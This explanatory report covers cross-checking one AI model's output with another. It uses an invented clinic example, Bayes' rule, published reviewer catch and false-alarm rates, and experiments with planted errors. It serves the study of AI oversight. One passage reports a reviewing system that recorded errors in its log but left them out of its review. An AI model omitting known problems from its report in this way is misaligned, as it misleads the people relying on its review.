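# Using one AI model to check another when the user cannot judge the work

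## The user's problem and the basic procedure

Cross-checking AI output means giving one AI model's work to a second model and asking whether it is correct. The models are large language models, the software behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which generate text, analysis and code in reply to a written request. Experts cross-check to save time, while other people, who have the harder problem, do it because they have no better way to tell a good answer from a bad one.

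The procedure involves three parties. The *user* wants the work and will act on it. The *author model* produced it. The *reviewer model* checks it, and may come from another company or be the same model in a new conversation. The user can type requests to both models and read their replies, but cannot retrain either one and has no answer key. The user can read the work and may understand most of its sentences, but cannot tell whether it is right. An expert could evaluate the reviewer model's objection directly and reject it if it was wrong, but this user needs some other basis for deciding whether to believe it.

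Some UK business leaders already use one AI to fact-check another, according to *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026), a November article on a survey by GWI, a company that sells audience data. The headline called the habit "an accident waiting to happen". In the survey, 81% of these leaders said AI is an everyday tool for them, and 56% said they had relied on AI for a major decision and later found that what it told them was wrong or misleading. The 56% would not include leaders who never discovered the error.

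Users often already have access to a second model. Datarails polled 270 chief financial officers and found that finance teams use an average of 2.5 general-purpose models and spend 26% of the working week checking AI output, according to IT Pro's *Finance teams are wasting a quarter of their week checking AI slop*. Datarails sells software to finance departments, so it has an interest in the 26% figure being high. The evidence on the general public is older and less specific. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they check at least some of the time, for example against other online resources. The paper also notes that there is little research on how people check AI output in ordinary life.

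### The clinic example

This report uses an invented example throughout. A clinic manager has introduced a reminder system and wants to know whether it cut missed appointments. Patients missed 120 of 1,000 visits before the reminders and 90 of 1,000 afterwards. She gives the figures to an AI model, which returns a tidy page of analysis headed "a 3% fall, statistically significant". She is not a statistician, and she wants to use the result to argue for keeping the system.

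The analysis has three flaws:

- **The percentage.** The rate of missed visits went from 12% to 9%. That is a fall of 3 percentage points, or, in relative terms, 30 fewer missed visits out of 120, which is 25%. A fall of 3% from a rate of 12% would leave it at about 11.6%.
- **The test.** The usual test for comparing two proportions treats the 2,000 visits as 2,000 separate coin tosses. On that footing it gives a p-value of about 0.03 (the probability of a gap at least this large if nothing had really changed), which is under the customary threshold of 0.05. But some patients came several times, and a person who misses one appointment is likelier to miss the next. Repeat visits therefore carry less information than the same number of visits by different people, and the p-value is probably too small.
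- **The records.** Around the time the reminders began, the clinic changed how it records missed visits. Some or all of the fall could come from the new bookkeeping.

Anyone with a calculator can find the percentage error in the four numbers on the page. Finding the problem with the test requires some statistics and the knowledge that patients came back. The change in record-keeping isn't mentioned on the page, and only the manager knows about it, but she hasn't realized that it matters.

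### Why a second model might help

People have long observed that finding or confirming a flaw can take less skill than producing flawless work, which is the reason for using a second model as a checker. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI built an early version of this idea in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained models to critique answers, hoping the critiques would help people judge work too hard for them to evaluate unaided.

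Two of their test tasks show how this works. In one, a model adds two six-digit numbers, and a critique names one wrong digit and its correct value. If the model answers 1,505,629 for 505,579 + 900,050, the critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. The reader can check this without redoing the whole sum, because 5 plus 9 is 14 and nothing carries over from the column before. The other task is a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The solver has to assign true or false to each of a set of letters so that every condition in a long list holds, and each condition can be satisfied in three ways. Finding such an assignment can be very hard, but a critique names one condition that fails, and the reader can confirm the failure by looking up the values of three letters.

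In both cases the objection points to one spot, which someone who could not have produced the answer can check. Saunders and colleagues picked these tasks partly because critiques of them are easy to evaluate, so the tasks show that such cases exist but are little evidence of how common they are. In the clinic analysis, the manager can check some objections fully and others only in part. If a reviewer model writes that the 3% should be 25%, she can divide 30 by 120. If it writes that the test wrongly assumes independent visits, she can find that sentence and confirm that patients came back, but she still has to take the statistics on trust.

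Checking may be easier than solving for the model as well as for the user. *Hard2Verify* (2025) compared the two tasks on difficult, open-ended mathematics problems. Three models wrote solutions in steps, human annotators marked each step right or wrong, and each model then judged the steps of its own solutions. On all but a few problems, a model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly.

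The comparison sets a low bar for checking. A reviewer that approved every step without reading it would agree with the annotators on exactly the steps that were right, so its score would equal the model's original success rate. To beat that rate, a model has to reject more wrong steps than right ones. The models did, but that is a more modest finding than "checking is easier than solving".

*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) states that verification is not universally easier than generation. Checking is easier when it ends in a specific objection than when it ends in approval. For example, a reviewer can show that a lease harms the tenant by finding one bad clause, but to confirm that no clause does, it has to read the lease about as carefully as the first model should have.

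The same paper offers a small piece of algebra for what remains after a review. Let α be the share of claims that are wrong, c the share of those wrong claims that sit in a blind spot common to author and reviewer, δ the chance that the reviewer flags a wrong claim outside the blind spot, and ρ the chance that a flag leads to the claim's repair or removal. The wrong claims outside the blind spot that survive the review then make up

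α(1 − c)(1 − ρδ)

of all claims, and the αc inside it survive as well. Take 100 claims of which 10 are wrong, 3 of them in the common blind spot. If the reviewer flags 60% of the other 7, and 80% of flags lead to a repair, between 6 and 7 wrong claims are still there at the end. The numbers are made up, but they show how quickly a decent-looking reviewer loses its effect. For a user without expertise ρ deserves particular attention, because a correct objection that the user wrongly dismisses repairs nothing. The expression also has no term for right claims that a mistaken objection spoils.

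The same model can act as both author and reviewer, because a second pass can find errors that the first missed. *VeriHarness* (2026), a paper on checking the work of AI systems over long tasks, gives four reasons for this. A reviewer has a narrower job and can spend all its effort testing particular claims in finished work. Several attempts at the same task may have produced conflicting values, which give the reviewer a specific discrepancy to investigate. The reviewer can also check a doubtful claim by running a new calculation or looking up a source, while the author had the same tools but no particular reason to use them on that claim. Finally, its developers may have given it checklists drawn from past failures. An ordinary user can give the model the narrower job simply by asking for a review. Getting a conflicting value takes another request, and getting outside evidence depends on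 whether the model can search or run calculations. The user could also paste in a checklist, but writing a good one takes some of the expertise that the user lacks.

### Critique and blind re-solving

There are two basic ways to run the check.

In a **critique**, the reviewer model looks for faults in the finished work. The manager opens a new conversation, pastes in her original question and the analysis, and asks what is wrong with the analysis, where, and why. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) used this kind of request in one of its experimental set-ups. It told the reviewer that the text was a user's prompt to an AI followed by the output, then asked it to check whether the output had errors, say where they were, and give reasons. The reviewer either lists its objections or passes the work.

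In **blind re-solving**, the manager gives the second model the same question and four numbers she gave the first, without showing it the first answer, and compares the two results herself. If one model reports a 3% fall and the other a 25% fall, she knows that the difference needs explaining, but not which figure to use. A mismatch doesn't always mean that either model made an error, since "3 percentage points" and "25%" can describe the same change. In the Datarails survey, 56% of the finance chiefs said that AI had given different answers to members of one team who used the same prompt and data, so some disagreement will occur even without a change of model. Re-solving suits questions with a short answer. It is harder to use for code, because two correct programs can look very different and a user who cannot read code cannot compare them by eye.

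The two forms can overlap in practice, because a reviewer asked for a critique may work out its own answer along the way. *Variation in Verification* (2025) sorts reviews by whether this happens. In some, the reviewer only inspects the work, pointing to a missing step or an unsupported inference without settling what the right answer is. In others, it works out all or part of its own solution and compares the work with that. An inspecting review of the clinic analysis might read "the analysis does not justify treating the visits as independent", while a re-solving one might read "the relative fall is 25%". Neither is blind, since the reviewer could see the original answer throughout.

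Some products now run these checks automatically. Researcher, the report-writing agent in Microsoft Copilot, has one mode for each form. In Critique, one of OpenAI's GPT models drafts the report and Anthropic's Claude then goes over it, according to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*. Critique is the default where an organisation has switched on Anthropic's models. In Model Council, GPT and Claude each write a full report on the same question, and a summary sets out where they agree and diverge. According to Microsoft's launch announcement, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a separate judge model compares the two reports and writes the summary. The new features require membership of Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme.

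Copilot CLI, the command-line coding assistant from the code-hosting site GitHub, has a critic called "rubber duck", named after programmers' habit of explaining their code to a toy duck to find mistakes. GitHub made the feature generally available in June (GitHub, 2026). According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the critic runs on a different model from the one doing the work, on the theory that it is less likely to have the same blind spots. It can read the code but not change it, and for each problem it reports the issue, its impact and a suggested fix. In one case GitHub published at launch, the critic pointed to a loop that overwrote the same entry on every pass, which dropped three of four search categories from every query without an error message.

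In both products, though, the critique goes first to a model. Researcher's reviewer produces an improved report, and in Copilot CLI the main agent decides what to do with the feedback and summarizes it for the user. This is convenient and may be enough for an expert. Users who cannot judge the work may be better off doing the procedure by hand, because the full text of an objection is often the only part of the exchange they can check.

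### Terms

The sections that follow use a few more terms, most of them for ways in which a review can go right or wrong.

| Term | Meaning | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | The reviewer's written account of what is wrong with the work and where | "The 3% in the heading should read 3 percentage points" |
| Catch rate | The share of real errors that the reviewer reports (research papers call it recall) | The reviewer reports one flaw of the three |
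| False acceptance | The reviewer passes work that is wrong | "The analysis is sound" |
| False alarm | The reviewer objects to something that is right | An objection to the starting rate of 12% |
| Precision of a pass | The share of passed answers that are in fact correct | Of all the analyses that the reviewer has passed for the manager, the share that were right |
| Correlated errors | Two models are wrong on the same questions, or give the same wrong answer, more often than chance would produce | Both models habitually treat repeat visits as independent |
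| Model family | Models from one developer that share a design and much of their training | Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet |
| Fresh session | A new conversation in which the reviewer sees the work but not the conversation that produced it | The manager pastes the analysis into an empty chat window |

The manager cannot observe most of these quantities. She sees a pass or an objection, once, for one piece of work.

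## How far a pass or an objection should change the user's confidence

The manager should trust the clinic analysis somewhat more if the reviewer model passes it and somewhat less if the reviewer objects. How much more or less depends on three rates: the author model's error rate on this kind of work, the reviewer's catch rate, and the reviewer's false-alarm rate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines the three. The rates in the worked examples below are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, except where a named study measured them.

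### The calculation for a critique

Suppose the author model gets 20% of such analyses wrong. The reviewer objects to 60% of the wrong ones, and also to 20% of the right ones. For every 100 analyses, that gives these counts:

| | Reviewer objects | Reviewer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis is wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Analysis is right | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

Before the review, each analysis has a 20% chance of being wrong. The reviewer passes 72 analyses, of which 8 are wrong, so a pass lowers that chance to 8/72, or 11%. It objects to 28, of which 12 are wrong, so an objection raises the chance to 12/28, or 43%. Even after an objection from this reviewer, the work is still more likely to be right than wrong.

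In symbols, let e be the author's error rate, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate. Then:

P(wrong after a pass) = e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

P(wrong after an objection) = ec / [ec + (1 − e)f]

The same rule is easier to use with odds. The odds that the analysis is wrong start at 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. An objection multiplies them by c/f, which is 3 here, and gives 3 to 4. A pass multiplies them by (1 − c)/(1 − f), which is one half, and gives 1 to 8.

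If the reviewer passes 71% of wrong analyses instead of 40%, and everything else stays the same, it passes 14.2 wrong analyses along with the 64 right ones. That means 18% of the analyses it passes are wrong. A pass then lowers the chance of error only from 20% to 18%, which hardly justifies running the check. The manager couldn't tell from a pass which reviewer they had, because "the analysis is sound" reads the same from either one.

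The calculation uses only the verdict, but a critique usually contains more than that. The 43% matters only for objections the manager has to take on trust, not for those she has checked herself, as she can with the percentage error.

### Why passes and objections carry different weight

A pass is strong evidence that the work is correct if the reviewer misses few errors, and an objection is strong evidence of an error if the reviewer raises few false alarms. A reviewer can be good at one and poor at the other, and the reviewers that have been tested differ a great deal in this respect.

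*RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested 12 models as reviewers of hardware design code, using 114 designs, each in a correct and a buggy version. Most of the models rarely accepted a buggy version, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. GPT-4.1 mini, one of the weaker reviewers, accepted only 2.6% of the buggy versions and rejected 53.5% of the correct ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found the opposite pattern in eight judge models' verdicts on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. On average, the judges accepted 93.1% of the right answers but also 50.7% of the wrong ones.

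The next table puts these rates into the formula, with the author's error rate still assumed to be 20%.

| Reviewer | Wrong work it passes | Right work it objects to | Chance of error after a pass | Chance of error after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assumed reviewer | 40% | 20% | 11% | 43% |
| Assumed reviewer that misses more | 71% | 20% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 mini on hardware code (*RTLReviewBench*) | 2.6% | 53.5% | 1.4% | 31% |
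| Average judge on MATH-500 (Iyengar) | 50.7% | 6.9% | 12% | 64% |

A pass from the hardware reviewer is good reason for confidence in the work, and an objection is only a slight reason for doubt. An objection from the mathematics judges means the answer is probably wrong, but about one in eight of the answers they pass is also wrong.

A reviewer's verdict should not change the user's confidence if the reviewer's catch rate equals its false-alarm rate. A reviewer that objects to everything, for example, has a catch rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%, so its objection multiplies the odds that the work is wrong by 1. A reviewer that never objects is equally useless. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) found something close to this in two models from early 2025. DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 called genuine solutions to olympiad mathematics problems correct about as often as they called wrong solutions correct.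 A user would have learned almost nothing from either model's verdicts, however confident they sounded.

The author's error rate matters as much as the reviewer's quality. Here is the first assumed reviewer again, checking authors of different strength:

| Author's error rate (assumed) | Chance of error after a pass | Chance of error after an objection |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 14% |
| 20% | 11% | 43% |
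| 50% | 33% | 75% |

When the model being checked is strong, most objections are false alarms because so much of its work is right. A third of the work that passes is wrong if the model is weak, so a pass is least reliable on hard questions, where a user is most likely to want one.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) gives a real example with a low error rate. An automated system had accepted 14,274 claims about heart treatment, and experts checked 100 of them without seeing the verdicts. The paper estimates that 3.2% of all the accepted claims were wrong. The experts found errors in 27.3% of the claims that a second judge model had disputed, against 2.2% in a random sample. A disputed claim was therefore about twelve times as likely to be wrong as a randomly sampled one, but nearly three quarters of the disputed claims were still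 right. These percentages are rough because the experts found only five errors in all, but they fit what Bayes' rule predicts when the work is mostly right and the reviewer is decent.

So it makes sense to respond to an objection by checking the work further rather than discarding it. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a workflow for economic theory in which OpenAI's Codex attacks results another model proposed. Each Codex finding is treated as a lead for a person to sort out, since many are complaints about conventions or demands for needless generality. A claim that survives has withstood only the attacks Codex tried.

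### The calculation for blind re-solving

In blind re-solving, the evidence is whether two separate answers match. Suppose each model is right on 80% of questions and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. Both are then right on 64% of questions (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). Suppose also that when both are wrong, their answers match one time in three, as they would if each question had three wrong options and the models picked among them at random. The models then give the same wrong answer on about 1.3% of questions. They agree on 65.3% of questions in total, and 98% of those shared answers are correct (64/65.3).

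Real models tend to get the same questions wrong. Suppose each model is still right 80% of the time, but both are wrong on 12% of questions instead of the 4% expected if their errors were independent. Each model is then wrong alone on another 8%, so both are right on 72%. Suppose also that when both are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time, the average that *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found on one multiple-choice test. They then share a wrong answer on 7.2% of questions, so when they agree, they are right 91% of the time (72/79.2).

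In the extreme case, the two models make exactly the same errors, so they agree on every question. Both are right on 80% of the questions, and the second model's agreement adds nothing to what the user already knew.

The general formula is short. If both models are right on a share b of questions and both wrong on a share w, and their wrong answers coincide with probability s, then:

P(correct when they agree) = b / (b + ws)

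| Assumed overlap of errors | How often the models agree | Answer correct when they agree | First model correct when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, wrong answers coincide 1 time in 3 | 65% | 98% | 46% |
| Both wrong on 12%, wrong answers coincide 60% of the time | 79% | 91% | 38% |
| All errors shared | 100% | 80% | (they never disagree) |

Going down the table, the models agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right. In the first two rows, disagreement is a strong warning because it lowers the first model's chance of being right from 80% to below 50%. The second model may also be wrong, though. In the middle row, both models are wrong in 23% of their disagreements.

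Wrong answers can also coincide more than 60% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question on a Colombian law test chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If the middle row used that figure, an answer the models agreed on would be correct 87% of the time.

Agreement between two models is better evidence against arithmetic slips when the question has an open numerical answer, because unrelated slips will hardly ever produce the same wrong number. It doesn't rule out a shared mistake in method. If both models treat the clinic's 2,000 visits as independent, both will report the same wrong p-value, about 0.03.

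### Asking again until the reviewer passes

A user who gets an objection can keep submitting new answers from the author model until the reviewer passes one. This helps, but only up to a point. The first assumed reviewer passes 72 of every 100 attempts, and 64 of those 72 are right. The answer the user ends up with therefore has an 89% chance of being right, whether it took two attempts or ten.

The limit is the precision of a pass. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) call the difference between this limit and the author's unaided accuracy "verifier gain", which is 9 percentage points in the example. They tested the procedure on 144 pairings of author and reviewer, allowing up to ten attempts per question, and the measured improvements were closer to the predicted ones at ten attempts than at three. Only a better author or a reviewer that better distinguishes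 right answers from wrong ones can raise the limit. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the author's effect, showing that a passed answer is more likely to be wrong when the author is weaker.

Even 89% is optimistic, because it assumes that every new attempt has the same 80% chance of being right. Models often fail repeatedly on the same problem. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B, a small model, solved a set of 128 mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten tries at each would have produced at least one right answer on 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

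In the extreme case, the author is always right on 80 of 100 questions and always wrong on the other 20, however often the user asks, while the reviewer judges each submission afresh at its usual rates. In the first round, the reviewer passes 64 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so 11% of the passes are mistaken. That leaves 28 questions, 12 of them with wrong answers. In the second round, 27% of the passes are mistaken. The share keeps rising, so a pass in the fourth round deserves much less trust than a pass in the first. If the user keeps resubmitting the rejected questions, every answer eventually gets a pass, and 20 of the 100 are wrong, the same number as without review.

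*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found a milder form of this in programming tasks, with sets of automatic tests as the reviewer. Tasks that needed more attempts tended to be harder, and the programs that eventually passed on those tasks were more often wrong. When the researchers assigned a penalty to each faulty program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if the attempts carried no penalty. It could be zero when the author model was weak and the penalty for errors was high.

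Retries cannot correct a wrong answer that passes the first check. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that requested a new program only when the previous one failed a set of public tests. It therefore kept every first attempt that passed, but 17 of 54 such programs from one model and 9 of 49 from another failed the final grading.

Users can also have several reviewers check the same answer, or have one reviewer check it several times. If two verdicts were independent, a second pass would halve the odds of error again, lowering the chance that the answer is wrong from 11% to 6%. If the second reviewer repeats the first one's mistakes, the chance stays at 11%. On MATH-500, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. A majority vote over nine judge calls accepted slightly more of the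 wrong answers than a single call did (53.4% against 50.7%), along with slightly more of the right ones. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. Extra opinions can help, but a user without an answer key can't tell whether they do in her case.

### Estimating the rates

The manager could easily do this arithmetic if she knew what numbers to use. She doesn't, because measuring a catch rate requires a set of answers that somebody already knows are wrong. Counting the judge's verdicts isn't enough. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that a judge that calls everything correct reports 100% accuracy for any model it checks.

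Published rates are a poor substitute, because they change with the task. In *RTLReviewBench*, the reviewers' average accuracy fell from 86% to 67% on a harder set of designs. The most likely kind of error also changes. When the hardware reviewers erred, they mostly rejected good work. But when models checked their own answers to questions about medical images in *Verification Mirage* (2026), the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 56 times the odds of rejecting a right one. Error rates also depend on which model produced the work. Iyengar found that a fixed set of programming tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from a weak model, Vicuna-7B, and 31% of those from GPT-4o, whose mistakes were harder for the tests to expose.

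A rough estimate from the user's own material is possible. Software engineers have long hidden known bugs in programs to see how many their testers find, and the same trick works on a reviewer model:

1. Collect about ten pieces of work that are known to be right and resemble the work in question. They could be reports that an accountant has signed off, or textbook exercises with published solutions.
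2. Make a copy of each and put one error into it.
3. Give all twenty to the reviewer in random order, each in a fresh session and with the same wording as a real request.
4. Count a catch only when the reviewer names the planted error, and count a false alarm whenever it objects to an untouched original.

The originals are as important as the altered copies, because a reviewer that objects to everything would get a perfect score on a test made only of errors. Requiring the reviewer to name the error keeps lucky guesses from counting as catches. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) used both precautions to test whether reviewers notice that an answer relies on a clause no longer in force. In one set-up, the reviewer caught 31 of 42 planted errors for the right reason and objected to 13 of the 42 matching correct answers.

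Twenty cases give only a rough estimate of how reliable a reviewer is. If the reviewer catches 6 of 10 planted errors, the usual 95% interval for its catch rate runs from about 31% to 83%. If it objects to 2 of 10 originals, the interval for false alarms runs from about 6% to 51%. These ranges overlap, so the test can't rule out that the reviewer is useless. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) had the same problem with 15 correct database queries. One model objected to 47% of them and two others to none, yet the differences between the models were not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues suggest ten cases of each kind as a pilot, and in one of their examples it takes about 200 cases to estimate an author's accuracy to a range of 10 percentage points. A small test can still expose a reviewer that objects to nearly everything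 or nearly nothing, which is worth an hour of a user's time.

The author's error rate is the remaining unknown. The best source is past work whose outcome has since become clear, such as forecasts that came due or code that later broke. A user with many reviews on record can also work backwards, using a correction that Lee and colleagues take from medical statistics:

author's accuracy = (share of all work passed − share of wrong work passed) / (share of right work passed − share of wrong work passed)

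In the first example this gives (0.72 − 0.40)/(0.80 − 0.40) = 0.80, the correct value. The formula is unreliable when the reviewer is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero. For the reviewer that passes 71% of wrong answers, the denominator is 0.09, and a change of one percentage point in the pass rate moves the estimated accuracy by 11 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when a user applies rates measured on one author model to another, a small mismatch can produce a large error if the reviewer is weak. The reviewer therefore needs a new test whenever the author model changes.

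A non-expert who tests the reviewer with planted errors can plant only errors that she understands. The clinic manager can change a 25% to a 3%, but she wouldn't think to plant a faulty assumption about repeat visits, so her test would measure how well the reviewer catches slips in arithmetic but not how well it catches errors in statistics. Old answers from the author model that an expert later corrected are better test material, even if she has only four or five, because they contain the mistakes that model actually makes.

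## What a critique finds, misses and wrongly objects to

Researchers measure reviewer models by planting errors in a piece of work and counting how many the reviewer reports. Catch rates range from about 3% to about 95%. Better models catch more, but much of the variation comes from the type of error. Reviewers are fairly good at spotting incorrect statements but poor at noticing omissions.

### OpenAI's critic study

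In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, to write critiques of code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. For each bug, they wrote the comment that a colleague who spotted it would have made. They also had access to a critic model, and OpenAI asked them to make sure it missed each bug at least once in three tries, which pushed them towards harder bugs.

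The contractors then rated several critiques of the damaged code. OpenAI trained a second model to predict their ratings, and trained the critic to get high ratings. Contractors who knew where the bug was could tell a critique that had found it from one that merely sounded right. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

For comparison, other contractors from the same pool reviewed code without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each example. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than these contractors did. "LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" attributes this mostly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries. It also says some people could surely beat the models.

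Raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred the models' critiques of planted bugs to human ones more than 80% of the time. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, they preferred the model's critique 63% of the time. Those natural mistakes are closer to what a user faces, but somebody had already spotted each one, so they were probably easier for people to find than typical mistakes.

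The models' critiques also contained far more imaginary problems and nitpicks than the human ones. CriticGPT produced fewer than ChatGPT, but the paper calls the rate "still quite high". Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include both the real bug and a false one.

Some contractors started from CriticGPT's critique instead of a blank page. They often deleted comments and occasionally added some. These teams caught about as much as the model alone and kept fewer invented problems. The contractors could program, though, and the clinic manager has no comparable skill for deciding which of a statistician's complaints to delete. (How critiques affect the people who read them is a later subject.)

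OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not code. When the critic claimed to find a problem, a second person read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem seriously lowered the answer's quality. Without critiques, second raters marked "flawless" answers down that far only 6% of the time.

### Other tests, 2024 to 2026

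Other early results were worse. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, had experts check 900 answers from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B for mistakes that the models had made unprompted. A newer version of GPT-4 then checked GPT-4's answers. It flagged 60% of the faulty answers when the original task was to write a maths problem to a specification, but only 12% when the task was to check a claim against evidence and 13% when it was to decide whether a question had an answer. Human experts caught between 82% and 96%. About nine in ten of GPT-4's objections were right, though objecting at random would have been right 62% of the time, because that share of the answers was wrong.

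*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested model graders on 1,884 versions of good answers with errors added and 516 harmless rewordings. On average, the graders missed more than half of the errors. GPT-4 Turbo failed to lower its mark for 54% of the answers with factual errors and 25% of those with reasoning errors. Those figures fell to 11% and 4% when it was also given a correct answer, but a user who had a correct answer wouldn't need the review. In some cases the grader mentioned the error in its explanation and still gave full marks, so the text of a review can be worth reading even when the verdict is favourable.

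Newer models do much better on some material. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting missed about 5% of faulty olympiad proofs. Being self-contained probably makes a proof easier to check.

Errors in scientific papers have been harder to find. *FLAWS* (2025) tested models on 713 cases, each a paper with an inserted error. No model identified more than 39.1% of the errors, even with ten guesses per paper. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested several reviewing systems on 115 papers, each with one altered finding, result or conclusion, and the best system caught 27% of the alterations. That system was built on a small model, so one built on a larger model might catch more. It had recorded some of the errors it missed in its working log but left them out of the review.

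### Ten ways to review 150 planted errors

*When Does a Second Model Help?*, which Song Tae-Eun published in October, comes closest to the user's choice between having a second model check the work and having the first model check it again. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write ten Python functions or classes, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. The same model then planted five errors in each of the 30 pieces, one of each type in the table below.

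There were ten review conditions. In four of them, Opus 4.6 reviewed its own work:

- in the conversation that had produced it
- a second time in that conversation
- as a separate helper that also saw the original request
- in a fresh session that showed it only the work

The other six conditions used GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash as the reviewer, each with and without the original request. Running every condition three times on every piece produced 900 sessions. Song excluded 14 failed calls and one run of 30 sessions whose records may not have been raw model output.

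| Planted error | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 (the author), fresh session | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 58% | 48% | 48% | 35% |
| Internal inconsistency | 53% | 37% | 38% | 33% |
| Gap in recoverability | 34% | 19% | 16% | 7% |
| Missing context | 26% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| Missing function | 21% | 19% | 14% | 17% |

The three outside reviewers in the table saw the original request, but the fresh-session reviewer did not, so the model is not the only difference between the columns. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Song's earlier preprint on those sessions, factual errors were also the easiest type to find in all four same-model conditions.

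Across all types, GPT-5.4 caught 38% of the planted errors, and Opus 4.6 in a fresh session caught 27%. A slightly smaller share of GPT-5.4's objections matched a planted error (29%, against 32% for Opus 4.6). On F1, which combines the two measures, GPT-5.4 scored 32.3 and Opus 4.6 scored 28.6, but the difference was not statistically significant. Opus 4.6 scored a little higher on code, and GPT-5.4 scored much higher on the tutorials.

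Song also counted the errors that pairs of reviews found together. In the first run, one fresh-session review by Opus 4.6 matched 56 of the 150 errors, and one by GPT-5.4, also without the request, matched 64. Both matched 35 of the same errors, so together they matched 85. Two fresh-session reviews by Opus 4.6 together matched 64.

The mixed pair's lead of 21 errors over the same-model pair is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that mixing the models produced it, because a single GPT-5.4 review had already matched as many errors as two Opus 4.6 reviews combined. Two GPT-5.4 reviews are a fairer comparison. On the 29 pieces for which no session had failed, the mixed pair matched 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair matched 76, a gain of 4 percentage points (95% interval from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 10). Mixing may have a real benefit, but the data are equally consistent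 with nearly all of the lead coming from GPT-5.4 being the stronger reviewer.

The totals of 85 and 64 are also the highest for each type of pair. Across all the runs, mixed pairs matched between 67 and 85 errors, and pairs of Opus 4.6 reviews matched between 45 and 64. The fresh-session reviewer matched 56 errors in its first run, 37 in its second and 29 in its third. Adding a third reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the best mixed total only from 85 to 87.

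Gemini 2.5 Flash was the weakest reviewer, even though the errors it found overlapped least with those Opus 4.6 found. On average, 37% of the errors that either model found were found by both, compared with 46% for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, and 52% for two sessions of Opus 4.6. Flash caught only 20% of the planted errors overall, and fewer than the fresh-session reviewer in every row of the table. Its F1 was 24.0. A larger share of its objections hit a planted error (35%) than of GPT-5.4's, so its problem was missing errors rather than raising wrong objections. On this evidence, a user who already had Opus 4.6 open would have gained nothing by taking the work to Flash instead of to a new Opus 4.6 chat.

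**How far to trust these numbers.** I would trust the order of the rows more than the percentages. The study has one author, and the earlier preprints it builds on had no peer review. All the texts were in Korean. An automatic matcher decided whether an objection described a planted error, and nobody audited its decisions. It could credit an objection that named the right line but not the error. It may also have missed errors that Opus 4.6 found, because it looked for Korean keywords and Opus 4.6 wrote 20 of its 30 first-run reviews in English. The models date from early 2026 or before, and all have newer successors.

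A side trial on 12 news articles gave the same ranking. Over three reviews, GPT-5.4 found 77% of 43 known errors and the author model found 56%. Only about 13% to 16% of the reviewers' objections matched a known error.

Developers who use a second model at work report similar experiences. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a programmer who blogs as paddo (2026) went through five weeks of logs and found 51 reviews in which another model checked a code change that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of them, the second model found at least one serious bug, such as a refund that the program counted twice after a payment timed out. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong. Paddo more or less admits that this is an anecdote. Claude decided which findings were real, 12 of the 29 reviews concerned one large change, and some code had changed between the two reviews.

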